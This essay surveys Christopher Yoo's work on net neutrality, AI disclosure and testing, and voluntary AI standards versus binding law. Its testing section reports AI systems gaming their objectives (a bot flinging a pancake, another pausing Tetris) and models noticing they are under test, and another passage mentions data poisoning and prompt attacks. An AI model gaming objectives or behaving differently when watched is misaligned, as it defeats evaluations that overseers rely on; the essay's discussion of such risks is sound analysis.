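# Christopher S. Yoo on technology law, competition and AI governance

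## Yoo's career and the dispute over net neutrality

Christopher S. Yoo is an American legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania who writes about communications networks, antitrust, copyright and, more recently, artificial intelligence. He became known in the mid-2000s as one of the first academics to oppose net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must not block, slow or favour particular traffic. He proposed network diversity instead, under which networks may differ in design and in how they handle traffic, so that users with different needs can find one that suits them. In his later work on AI, he prefers voluntary technical standards to new statutes and reuses much of his reasoning from the net neutrality dispute.

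Yoo took a business degree at UCLA before he studied law at Northwestern, and most of his writing draws on economics. According to *Curriculum Vitae for Christopher S. Yoo* (2021), he clerked for Judge A. Raymond Randolph of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., and then for Justice Anthony Kennedy of the Supreme Court. Before and after the second clerkship, he practised at the law firm Hogan & Hartson, where John Roberts, now Chief Justice, headed the appellate group. He taught at Vanderbilt from 1999 and moved to Penn in 2007, where he also holds posts in communication and computer science. According to *Christopher Yoo*, a profile from the Colorado technology policy center Silicon Flatirons, he advises the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars, on its principles of civil liability for AI. He also co-chairs an academic board at the International Telecommunication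 Union, the UN agency for telecommunications.

Yoo founded Penn's Center for Technology, Innovation and Competition (CTIC), which runs conferences, workshops and visiting posts for scholars of law, economics and engineering. Its 2026 programme ranged from space technology to a conference on AI governance in Seoul (CTIC, 2026). In Penn Law's *CTIC*, a profile from the center's fifth year, Yoo said he tries to put two speakers on each side of a four-person panel. He also wanted people from industry to attend, because he thinks academics often theorise in ways that miss what companies do.

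That profile names no funders. Yoo's listed research grants came mostly from public bodies, including the US National Science Foundation (in one case jointly with the chipmaker Intel), Germany's economics ministry and Thailand's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. He has also worked for one side of the industry, writing a white paper on network diversity in February 2006 for the National Cable & Telecommunications Association, the cable companies' trade body. In a footnote to *Network Neutrality and the Economics of Congestion* (2006), Yoo disclosed that the association had retained him as a consultant after the research was substantially complete, and wrote that the views were his own. He had already set out network diversity in a 2005 article, which supports his statement on the main point.

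### The case for network diversity

Data crosses the internet in small blocks called packets, which routers pass along one at a time. The internet's basic protocols, known as TCP/IP, handle packets first come, first served, with no guarantee of when they will arrive or whether they will arrive at all. Engineers call this "best efforts". *Network Neutrality in an Increasingly Diverse World* (Yoo, 2016) defines net neutrality as a requirement that providers keep to this design and not discriminate between traffic based on its source, content or application, whether by blocking it or by charging different amounts to deliver it. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, coined the term in a 2002 conference talk and published the argument in *Network Neutrality, Broadband Discrimination* (Wu, 2003). The organisers then invited Yoo to respond, which he did in *Would Mandating Broadband Network Neutrality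 Help or Hurt Competition?* (Yoo, 2004).

Yoo's argument begins with congestion. Suppose two neighbours share a link that carries 10 megabits a second. One is on a video call that uses 2 megabits a second. The other is downloading a one-gigabyte (8,000-megabit) file, which uses the remaining 8 megabits a second and keeps 5 megabits of packets queuing at the router. If the router sends packets in the order they arrive, each packet of the call waits half a second behind that queue. If the router sends the call's packets first, their wait drops almost to zero, and the download still takes 1,000 seconds because it still gets 8 megabits a second.

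In his published exchange with Wu, *Keeping the Internet Neutral?* (Wu and Yoo, 2007), Yoo wrote that a half-second delay hardly matters for email but can be "catastrophic" for internet telephony or streaming video. A strict ban on treating applications differently would forbid networks from reordering traffic to prevent such delays in calls.

The neighbours also pay the same flat monthly fee, although one of them is slowing the other down. The textbook remedy is to charge users for the congestion they add, but Yoo argued that the costs of metering and billing can cancel out the gain. He borrowed an alternative from the economist Ronald Coase's study of lighthouses. Nobody could bill a passing ship for the light it used, but port calls were easy to count and served as a rough proxy. A provider could likewise restrict activities that tend to use a lot of capacity, such as running a file server,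 so that light users don't subsidise heavy ones. This proxy is crude, because a restriction on file servers would also block a large transfer at four in the morning, which may delay nobody.

In *Beyond Network Neutrality* (2005), Yoo argued that advocates of net neutrality were trying to protect competition in the wrong market. Websites and applications already competed fiercely, while the last mile, the connection into the home, was concentrated and hard to enter. If every network must carry all traffic in the same way, networks can compete only on price and size, and the largest wins. If networks may differ, he thought three could survive: one built for email and web pages, one for secure commerce, and one for time-sensitive traffic such as calls. Exclusive deals could also help a smaller network, as the satellite broadcaster DirecTV used its rights to American football to compete with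 cable. Yoo also told Wu that companies such as Google began investing in wireless broadband after a 2005 Supreme Court ruling made clear that they could not count on regulation to guarantee them access to existing lines.

Yoo's view of how the law should treat a practice that might help or hurt depends on the difference between ex ante rules, which bind before any harm occurs, and ex post law, which authorities apply case by case afterwards. American antitrust law bans outright only practices that almost always do damage. It judges the rest under the "rule of reason", which allows a practice until a challenger shows that it harms competition. Yoo wanted the law to apply the rule of reason to providers that charge websites for faster delivery.

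He gave two reasons for preferring it to a ban. The first was that experts predict badly. Many had warned that America Online's purchase of Time Warner would create an unbeatable internet giant, but the merged business failed. The second was that a mistaken ban prevents anyone from discovering the mistake. Yoo made an exception for experiments that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, but he judged that net neutrality involved neither. He would also accept a narrow measure against providers that block a service competing directly with their own. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, had dealt with such a case in 2005, when Madison River, a small telephone company, blocked its broadband customers from making internet calls.

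### The replies

In his exchange with Yoo, Wu accepted that some discrimination between kinds of traffic is useful, including to manage congestion. His concern was how providers with market power treat newcomers. A telephone company that earns $30 a month from an ordinary line, for example, has a strong incentive to obstruct a $5 internet service that replaces it. Yoo replied that a provider gains by making its network as valuable as possible, because it can then charge more for it. Wu thought companies were reluctant to change their pricing in that way, and noted that providers in Mexico and elsewhere had blocked internet calls or tried to.

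Wu also worried about favouritism. In the example of the two neighbours, suppose the provider sells priority to one video-call company. A rival's calls still wait half a second, although the link could carry both companies' calls without delay, and customers gradually move to the company with the contract, regardless of which product is better. Selling priority also gives the provider less reason to add capacity, because companies will pay for priority only while ordinary traffic is slow.

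Yoo replied that customers would desert a network that chose badly. That holds only if they have another network to switch to, and Yoo himself saw little danger in exclusive deals once households had at least three broadband options. Most American homes then had two. Yoo expected more, because equipment was getting cheaper and an entrant that failed could resell its radio spectrum. Wu doubted it. Verizon, already an incumbent, was spending about $1,500 per home to lay fibre and could expect perhaps $50 to $100 a month in revenue, so recovering that expense would take fifteen to thirty months of gross income. Much of the dispute depends on this forecast, because Yoo's remedy is fairly safe with several competing networks, but with only two, applications firms would have to rely on the restraint of companies that may be their rivals.

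Barbara van Schewick, a computer scientist and law professor at Stanford, and the legal scholar Brett Frischmann attacked Yoo's economics in a reply hosted by Stanford CIS. They accused him of using theory selectively, counting the harm users do one another through congestion but barely counting the benefits they create for one another. The neighbour's download might be a tool that later serves thousands of people who never pay the provider a cent. A provider deciding what to slow down will ignore that value because it earns nothing from it. The two critics thought the right comparison was with public infrastructure, which also gets congested and which societies keep open partly for these wider benefits.

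Yoo's opponents can also draw on the internet's history. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, the early network could not distinguish between applications, so providers could not interfere with them even if they wanted to. Providers later acquired equipment that can identify an application and block or slow it. The internet's growth under light regulation is therefore weak evidence of how providers behave once they can interfere.

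Case-by-case enforcement also has drawbacks, especially for start-ups. A firm with enough money to last a year may win its complaint only after it has closed. Yoo told Wu that a nondiscrimination rule would be hard to police and that large firms have more resources and experience for influencing regulators. Both points also apply to ex post complaints, where the newcomer must prove harm as well. Yoo has since criticized the delay himself. European regulators judge some new mobile services one at a time, and Briglauer and Yoo (2025), in *Efficiency and Effectiveness of Net Neutrality Rules in the Mobile Sector*, object that this creates uncertainty and delays products from reaching the market. In those cases the provider has to wait for a decision, whereas under Yoo's own proposal whoever the provider has shut out would have to wait.

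### What the studies found

The same paper by Yoo and the economist Wolfgang Briglauer is the fullest review of the evidence. It grew out of a project with the mobile operator Vodafone, though they say they wrote it independently afterwards, without further funding. They found ten empirical studies. All four that looked at investment reported that net neutrality rules reduced it, and three others estimated a loss of overall welfare.

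Those results deserve some weight, but the evidence is limited. One of the four investment studies used the share returns of American providers on a few days in May 2010, which show what investors expected rather than what providers built. The strongest study, *Net neutrality and highspeed broadband networks* (Briglauer, Cambini and colleagues, 2022), counted newly installed fibre connections across the mostly rich countries of the OECD over about two decades. In 2024 the FCC singled out that paper as rigorous but rejected its findings on methodological grounds and called the whole literature inconclusive. Briglauer and Yoo reply that a regulator could use the same reasoning to defend any intervention. Their objection is fair, although all four investment studies concern fixed lines and the review is about mobile networks.

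The mobile figures they supply are hard to interpret. Between 2008 and 2023, operators' capital spending rose 76 per cent in the United States and Canada and 38 per cent in Europe, where net neutrality rules are strict. But it rose 72 per cent in Latin America, where three of the four countries counted have adopted net neutrality. The authors acknowledge that such comparisons prove little.

Briglauer and Yoo also write that no empirical evidence supports the benefits claimed for the rules, yet they report a study that suggests one. The research firm WIK found that data allowances grew after Europe banned most zero-rating, the practice of not counting chosen apps' data against a customer's allowance. The increase was about 3.5 gigabytes in mid-priced plans. An earlier study by Austria's regulator had found no sign that zero-rating shrank allowances, so Briglauer and Yoo treat the question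 as open.

Newer figures come from GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade body. Its *Net neutrality in Latin America* (2026) puts operators' revenue 10 to 35 per cent lower in markets with net neutrality rules and links the shortfall to lower investment. Lower revenue for operators can also mean lower bills for others, although the study found no gain for consumers. Quello Center's *Understanding the Economics of Net Neutrality* summarises a more cautious survey of the theory, which found that paid priority can help or hurt, depending on how much competition there is and who invests in relieving congestion. The survey also warns against broad prescriptions.

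The record of what providers did when no rule stopped them is mixed. In 2006 Yoo quoted several FCC members who saw no evidence of a problem, and he noted that supporters of net neutrality themselves called reports of blocked internet calls "isolated". But providers forbade some customers to run file servers, home networks or the private connections that people use to work from home. In a larger case in 2007, tests showed that the cable company Comcast was interfering with BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. The FCC told Comcast to stop the next year. Yoo responded with a 2009 chapter that called for judging such network management case by case. In 2010 a court threw out the FCC's order because the agency lacked the authority to issue it.

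None of these studies can measure the loss Wu feared most, which was applications that never launched because a provider obstructed them. The investment that rules discourage is easier to measure, which biases the evidence somewhat towards Yoo's position.

### The law in 2026 and Yoo's place in it

American net neutrality policy has shifted with changes of administration. The FCC issued non-binding principles in 2005 and binding rules in 2010 and 2015, repealed them in 2018 and restored them in 2024. The 2024 rules banned blocking, slowing and paid priority. They allowed reasonable network management, so a provider that prioritised all video calls during congestion would have had a defence. That exception did not cover paid priority, which by then was mostly what the dispute was about.

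In January 2025 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit struck the rules down. The judges held that broadband is an "information service" under the Communications Act, so the FCC cannot regulate it as it regulates telephone companies. They relied on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the statutes they administer. Judge Richard Allen Griffin wrote that the precedent "means we can end the FCC's vacillations", as quoted by the consultancy Strand Consult. The ruling left the country without federal net neutrality rules but did not strike down state laws, such as the one California passed in 2018. A lasting return of federal rules would probably need an act of Congress. The European Union has kept its rules since 2015.

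Yoo described his position as a middle ground in 2006, and his admirers also describe it that way. The label rests on two points: he would let authorities stop a practice once someone has shown harm, and he would accept a narrow rule against blocking a direct competitor. Wu had already claimed the middle ground for net neutrality, placing it between full deregulation and forced changes to the industry's structure. Yoo rejected that claim in a footnote.

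The other label, deregulatory, rests partly on Yoo's default, which lets a provider proceed and places the burden of proof on whoever objects. It also rests on his recent work with Briglauer, which calls removing net neutrality rules the "first best" policy. The second-best option, which might be politically feasible, is looser rules on pricing and quality, with competition law as a backstop. General antitrust law would still apply under either policy, but "deregulatory" more accurately describes Yoo's current view of rules for internet providers.

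Modularity, a subject Yoo has often returned to, explains part of his distrust. A modular system is divided into parts that connect through fixed interfaces, so different firms can build different parts. The internet is the standard example. Someone writing a video-call program needs to know the protocol but nothing about the cables, which made entry cheap for the newcomers Wu wanted to protect.

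Yoo emphasizes the drawbacks of a fixed interface, which suits some uses better than others. A half-second queue is fine for a download but ruins a call. Yoo concluded that a government which makes one set of protocols compulsory is picking winners. Engineers can change a conventional interface when uses change, but they must first persuade a regulator if the interface is set by law. Yoo applies the same preference for experiment and doubt about ex ante rules to AI developers and digital platforms.

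## What Yoo thinks AI developers should disclose and test

Frank Pasquale, an American legal scholar, popularised the phrase "black box" for algorithms whose workings outsiders cannot see. In *The Black Box Society* (2015), he proposed making them transparent and intelligible as a first step, and many governments have issued similar statements. Yoo argued in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* (2024) that those statements are too general to guide anyone, and that disclosing an algorithm reveals less than people expect. He wanted developers also to disclose what data they used, how they tested the system, and how it behaves once people are using it.

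### What the code leaves out

The simplest transparency rule would require developers to disclose their code. A reader could then see which variables an algorithm uses and how heavily it weights each one. This would expose a lender whose software lowers applicants' scores because of their religion.

Yoo thought such a rule would miss a great deal. Many algorithms are too complex for a reader to follow. An algorithm can also discriminate without using a forbidden trait, by using other facts about a person as a proxy. A lender's software may use an applicant's postcode without ever receiving their race, and nothing in the code would look wrong. The bias may also come from the data. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that had reproduced the gender bias in its past hiring decisions.

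Someone reading the code can also make the opposite mistake. If a model is less accurate for women because of flaws in the data, the developer may have to use sex as a variable to correct the error. An inspector would then find a forbidden variable that the developer added to make the software fairer. Large language models are even harder to inspect because their weights are billions of unlabeled numbers.

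### The data behind the model

A model finds patterns in past data and works best on cases that resemble that data. Yoo illustrated this with weather forecasting. Conventional forecasting solves physical equations on a supercomputer, which can take hours, while newer AI models use statistical patterns in past weather. Early studies found the AI models more accurate and 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. The AI models also did better at predicting the paths of tropical cyclones. But the rarest extreme weather hardly appears in the records, so the models may miss it, and adding more data on ordinary days would not help. A forecaster who knows what the records cover can tell when to rely on the physical equations instead.

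Data can also go out of date. The property company Zillow used an algorithm to find and buy undervalued houses, and closed the programme after losing more than $1 billion. Yoo blames the pandemic, which changed the housing market in ways the company could not have predicted from past data. The example does not support the case for disclosure well, because Zillow ran the algorithm itself and could already find out what data it used.

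Yoo overstated the same point about chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-4 was originally trained on data up to September 2021, and he wrote that its answers about later events were "necessarily hallucinations". Even then, a model could decline to answer or guess correctly. The claim is also out of date, because chatbots can now search the web and answer from new pages. They still make mistakes, but these depend on which pages the search finds and how accurately the model uses them, and a customer can learn little about either from the cutoff date.

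The law limits how much developers can reveal. Code may be a trade secret, and the Supreme Court has held that the government may have to compensate a company if it passes the company's trade secrets to others. For this reason, Pasquale himself asked only for "qualified" transparency. Training data raise further problems. When Yoo wrote, American courts had not settled whether copyright law allows developers to train on protected works. European privacy law requires a legal basis for using personal data, and Italy's regulator banned ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. American computer-misuse law may also restrict collecting data from websites that forbid it.

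Most of these rules restrict how developers use data more than how they describe it. A developer can say that it trained on news articles without reprinting them. The risk that an honest description could help the newspapers sue is a stronger deterrent to disclosure.

### Tests before and after release

Yoo also wanted developers to explain their tests, because a pass means little to someone who doesn't know what the test covered. Some seat belts, for example, passed a crash test and then failed when testers moved the weight, which changed the angle of the pull on the floor anchors.

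AI systems can also meet a target in a way the designers never intended, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking. The designers of one pancake-flipping bot measured success by how long the pancake stayed off the floor, so the bot flung the pancake as high as it could. Another bot had to play Tetris for as long as possible, so it paused the game.

Models can also detect that they may be in a test, and some have written as much in their reasoning. This makes good test results weaker evidence of how a model will behave for customers, though it does not prove that the model behaves worse outside tests. Developers should therefore report how often a model appears to notice a test. Yoo does not ask for this in either of his essays on disclosure.

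Some problems appear only after release, when a system interacts with other people and other software. The economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker placed adverts for careers in science and technology that were supposed to reach women and men equally. More men saw them because other advertisers outbid the careers adverts to reach women. The data contained no bias against women, so inspecting it would not have revealed the problem. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began producing racist messages within sixteen hours of exposure to hostile users, who had found that it repeated what they wrote.

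Yoo concluded that any AI standard must include after-the-fact checks, though he admitted that nobody had settled what they should involve. Such checks work best when early errors are small and reversible. In the net neutrality dispute, he made an exception for experiments that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, but he did not apply that exception in either of his essays on AI.

### The five components of a standard

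In *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, Yoo (2026) turned these ideas into a list of what a private standard for AI should contain. The AI stack is the chain of firms behind one product, from data providers and model developers to fine-tuners and deployers. A hospital, for example, might buy a diagnostic tool from a company that adapted another firm's model. Yoo's main audience for disclosure has therefore changed since the 2024 essay. It is now the next firm in the chain, which needs to know what it is building on.

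Yoo expects each industry to need its own standards. His main example is a 2022 standard on the assumptions behind safety models for automated vehicles, published by the IEEE, an engineering body that writes private standards.

Yoo's first component is a set of performance requirements, which state what the system must do. The IEEE standard covers seven common scenarios rather than trying to define safe driving in general. According to Yoo, it lists 23 attributes that an inspector can verify and six that only real-world validation can demonstrate.

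The IEEE standard also illustrates a second component, validation methods. It lists seven: a systematic design process, a safety-by-design architecture, formal methods (mathematical checks of the software), robustness analysis, simulation, driving on a closed course, and driving on public roads. If a developer discloses that it relied mainly on simulation, a buyer can ask what the simulation left out.

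Yoo wants developers to describe the source, amount, accuracy, age and range of their data, along with correlations that could create proxies for forbidden traits. He does not use the IEEE standard to illustrate this, but a carmaker buying a vision system would want to know whether the training images included snow. The request for correlations suits a lender's table of incomes and postcodes better than a language model's training text, which has no such columns. Yoo accepts that full disclosure is impractical and suggests concentrating on the data that matter most for each use.

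Yoo also wants developers to disclose their use of synthetic data, which is computer-generated data that supplements real-world data. He argues that it improves a model at first, then degrades it and finally leads to "model collapse", because generated examples seldom include rare events. Collapse is a real danger when models learn only from other models' output. But *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik and colleagues, 2024), which Yoo cites, found that developers can avoid it by mixing in enough real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that models held up when each round of synthetic data was added to the original data instead of replacing it.

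OpenAI's sources include synthetic data, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). A customer needs to know how a developer produced such data and what the developer mixed it with, because quantity alone is a poor guide to quality.

Another component, protection against attacks, covers poisoned training data and prompts that make a model misbehave or reveal private material. Customers need to know what defences a developer has, but publishing the details helps attackers. Yoo points out this conflict without resolving it. Developers could describe their defences to customers in confidence, though the public would not learn about them.

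### How much risk is acceptable

Yoo's remaining component is a statement of acceptable risk. A system that is 99.999 per cent accurate makes one error in every 100,000 uses, or about 100 a day if people use it ten million times daily. Developers can reduce these errors but not eliminate them, and Yoo warns that greater accuracy means less innovation. A designer who spent the whole budget on security would have no product and still not achieve perfect security.

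He therefore measures risk against what would happen without the AI. He takes this second-best comparison from Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, which compares a self-driving car with a competent, licensed driver rather than with a world without road deaths. A regulator that compared AI with a perfect alternative might block a flawed product that would have replaced something worse.

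Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published safety analyses that found far fewer injury crashes among its cars than among human drivers over the same distance. If driverless cars had 20 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 100, a regulator who insisted on zero would keep the cars off the road and accept 80 more crashes.

Waymo's findings strongly support Yoo's method, although they come from the company and provide much weaker evidence about deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so a fleet must drive a very long way before anyone can compare its death rate with human drivers'. An average can also hide a specific fault. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure. A regulator can accept that the cars are safer overall and still act on a fault like that.

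The comparison is harder to make for a chatbot that gives medical advice, because without the chatbot one user might have seen a doctor and another might have done nothing. Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Yoo wants the standard to include the upstream provider's view on this. Patients and pedestrians bear much of the risk, but his essay gives them no clear say in the decision.

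### Should the public be told?

Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The law, AB 2013, lists twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether they contain personal information and whether the developer used synthetic data. Yoo thinks the law moves in the direction he favours, but he wants someone to check whether the list is complete and whether the benefits justify the burden.

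Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, doubt that such summaries achieve their aims. An illustrator may learn that a developer used a certain collection of images, but would need to query the training data to find out whether it includes a particular drawing. An auditor checking whether the data represent the population would need a large random sample or the whole dataset. Even representative data do not guarantee a fair model, and a developer can sometimes correct for unrepresentative data during training. This last point supports Yoo's emphasis on testing but also makes data disclosure a weaker safeguard than he suggests.

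False summaries are another problem, because outsiders can rarely detect them by examining the finished model. Shen and colleagues compare them with American food labels. In 1994 regulators found that 48 per cent of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. California's law names no enforcement agency, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, which a developer may prefer to a copyright lawsuit. Yoo's standards face the same difficulty, since he accepts that firms in the stack must be able to verify one another's work. A large customer can demand an audit in its contract, but a small one may have to trust the developer.

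Others want a public right to this information. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined, compares the California summary to an ingredient label. It gives the example of parents who want to know whether a child's chatbot was trained on datasets known to contain child sexual abuse material. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large developers control what people can learn about systems that are becoming part of everyday life. Yoo's approach mainly serves business customers, who can bargain for information. The best argument for making some disclosure public is that parents cannot bargain for it.

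The brief supports California against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which sued in December 2025. xAI argues that the law unconstitutionally compels speech, takes its trade secrets and is too vague. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but the company had to show that it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

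A federal appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remained in force, according to Popular AI. A broad free-speech ruling for xAI could threaten nearly any disclosure law, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains. Disclosure would then depend much more on private contracts and voluntary standards.

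## Voluntary standards or binding AI law

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) makes the fullest case for governing AI through voluntary standards. Alexander Mueller is a research fellow at Yoo's center at Penn. A private standard is a detailed, voluntary specification that firms, experts and others agree on in an open body. Lawyers often use "standard" to mean the opposite, a loose test such as reasonable care. Private standards are closer to detailed rules, so the dispute is about who should write such rules for AI. Mueller and Yoo expect that legislatures, courts or standards development organisations such as the IEEE will write them in any case.

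Mueller and Yoo compare private standards with government regulation as it works in practice. They treat both as imperfect options, because no system can be fast, expert and democratic all at once. Public accountability slows a process down, and the people who understand a technology best often have a stake in it. Mueller and Yoo mostly leave out mixtures of private standards and regulation, which matters because their main example of regulation, the EU's AI Act, is a mixture in which legislators set the requirements and private standards bodies fill in the technical detail.

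### The comparison on four dimensions

Mueller and Yoo begin with architecture, meaning how a system chooses its rules. A regulator picks one method that every firm must follow, even if it works badly, whereas private standards compete for users. Many people once expected Bluetooth to connect computers and phones to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it had better range and speed, and Bluetooth came to be used for headsets and keyboards. If a regulator had made Bluetooth compulsory for local networks, homes would have been left with a worse network.

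Competition between standards works less well, however, when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. Wi-Fi's buyers could notice its better range right away, but an employer who buys hiring software cannot easily see that it is biased, and the applicants it rejects did not choose the software.

Mueller and Yoo's example of a bad government standard is the Clipper Chip, encryption hardware that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that gave law enforcement a way to read encrypted messages. Few people adopted it, and the government gave up after the researcher Matt Blaze found serious flaws in the design. The episode supports their doubts about government engineering, but it is weaker evidence about binding law, because private companies were free to refuse the chip.

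A regulator could also set a target and let firms decide how to meet it, as with limits on air pollution. Mueller and Yoo reply that AI's risks can seldom be expressed as a number. A vague target would also hurt small firms most, because they cannot afford specialists to work out what satisfies it.

Their second dimension is expertise and participation. Private salaries for new AI PhDs can reach $800,000, and an agency would need people who understand medicine, cars and lending as well as AI. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) supports their argument, reporting that the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when it was about to gain new powers. An open standards body can draw on engineers across the industry and invite civil society groups to take part.

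Mueller and Yoo illustrate their point about speed with the first draft of the AI Act. European officials had spent more than a year on rules for systems with a single use when ChatGPT was released and gained 100 million users in two months. Lawmakers then had to rework the draft to cover general-purpose models. Mueller and Yoo argue that people in the industry would have seen the change coming.

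But private bodies have since delayed the same law. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing that has since been updated. The delay was one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules. In the bodies' defence, they were writing standards to support a new statute rather than recording what firms already did. They changed their procedures so that a smaller, less accountable group could finish the work, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy*. Mueller and Yoo warn that speed often reduces legitimacy in this way.

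They also warn against writing standards too early. In the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), backed by many governments, planned a complete design for computer networks, called OSI. The Internet Engineering Task Force instead approved protocols after seeing working versions. OSI proved too complicated, and the internet's protocols won. This is better evidence against writing standards before testing them than against government involvement, because ISO is itself a standards body, and the US Defense Department paid for the winning protocols and made its own network switch to them in 1983.

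The last dimension is reach across borders. A statute generally applies only within its own country, but companies anywhere can adopt a private standard and sell one product in many countries, provided no national law conflicts with it. Mueller and Yoo accept that this reach matters less for AI than for the internet, since two AI systems can follow different rules and both still work. They also accept that a treaty might harmonise rules better, but note that talks on privacy and data have repeatedly stalled.

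National rivalry affects private standards bodies too. When a Huawei candidate stood for a leadership post at 3GPP, which writes mobile network standards, representatives of other Chinese companies reportedly had to record proof that they had voted for that candidate. Mueller and Yoo suggest giving governments an open, advisory role so that they have less reason to interfere indirectly.

### What government would still do

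Mueller and Yoo want governments to enforce the promises firms make. If a company falsely tells customers that it follows a standard, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue it for deception. Authorities should also stop firms from using standards bodies to collude or shut out rivals, and might pay for poorer groups to take part.

Existing law would continue to apply. A bank that lets software decide on loans must still obey laws against lending discrimination, and a careless developer can face a negligence claim. Governments should also keep a credible threat of regulation, so that firms voluntarily adopt demanding standards to avoid rules they would like less.

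The European Commission's explanatory page *AI Act* calls existing legislation "insufficient" for AI. Its example is a job applicant who may be unable to find out why an AI system made a decision, and so cannot tell whether it was unfair. Such an applicant may have a good discrimination claim but no evidence for it. Mueller and Yoo concede that existing law fits AI imperfectly and adapts slowly, but argue that the risk of being sued gives firms a reason to adopt standards on bias and testing, which courts can then use as benchmarks. That risk is small, though, if the people harmed never learn enough to sue.

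### Politics, industry capture and cost

Alicia Solow-Niederman, a law professor at George Washington University, disputes the idea that standards are neutral engineering. *Can AI Standards Have Politics?* (2023) draws on the EU, China and the United States to argue that the people who write standards make value choices under political and economic pressure. If hiring software shortlisted 50 per cent of men and 42 per cent of equally qualified women, for example, whether it passed a bias test would depend on how large a gap the people who wrote the test chose to tolerate. Solow-Niederman argued that once people recognise such choices, it becomes harder to present a standard as the single best formula for everyone.

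Mueller and Yoo largely agree that standards contain such choices, but they reply that an open body gives people with different values a place to negotiate. The strength of this reply depends on who can afford to attend. Large companies employ full-time standards specialists, while a charity may struggle to follow a single committee. Critics therefore fear industry capture, in which companies steer a standard towards their own interests.

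Mueller and Yoo answer that companies capture regulators too. They cite a study in which industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did. They add that chipmakers, cloud companies, model developers and app makers want different things and can check one another. These differences help prevent one firm from dominating, but they protect the public less where all of these companies would prefer a weaker test. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that other voices can still be drowned out.

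In Mueller and Yoo's example, civil society groups make up 15 per cent of a standards body's participants, and most of them oppose a proposal. The proposal can still pass if nearly all of the other 85 per cent support it and the body has made a real effort to resolve the objections, because consensus in standards work does not require unanimity. To remedy this, Mueller and Yoo would sort participants into classes and require consensus within each one, so that the civil society groups could block the proposal.

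A veto would protect civil society from a bad standard but would not help it obtain a good one. Companies would have the same veto and could use it to stop a demanding test that everyone else wanted. More vetoes would also slow the process, which would weaken the authors' argument about speed.

Mueller and Yoo acknowledge the shortcomings of existing standards bodies. ISO and its partner, the International Electrotechnical Commission, run the most prominent AI standards effort, but independent experts and civil society groups must generally work through national organisations. The two bodies' main AI management standard costs 199 Swiss francs to read. Public authority can help widen access. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in access to standards that form part of EU law. *The U.S. and E.U. Framework of AI Standardization* (Rizzo and Hassan,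 2025) discusses that case and proposes a hybrid of market solutions and central oversight.

Even a good standard achieves little if firms ignore it. A shared data format helps a company sell its product, but a bias standard may only add costs. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge this and rely on the threat of regulation, the risk of lawsuits and the fear of bad publicity to give firms a reason to comply.

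Mueller and Yoo give a similar answer to the fear of a race to the bottom, in which companies take their work to whichever standards body is most lenient. If companies left, they argue, academics and civil society groups could stay behind and write a stricter standard, and the public would punish companies that chose the weaker one. But those groups would need money and technical knowledge to write it, and Mueller and Yoo say elsewhere that such groups often lack both.

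### Do firms bind themselves?

In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In November OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

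These agreements are good evidence for Mueller and Yoo's position. Both companies accepted outside scrutiny that could embarrass them and has no obvious sales benefit. But the two companies' terms differ, and Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish. A private standard would specify how much access any evaluator needs and what it may publish, and these agreements do not oblige other developers to offer the same terms.

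The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a much weaker shared commitment. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. The Next Web, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

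These companies were also subject to binding law. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as Stan explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The voluntary promises came within the next four months. That timing fits Mueller and Yoo's view that the threat of regulation encourages restraint, but does not prove it. It also makes the promises poor evidence of what companies would do without the threat.

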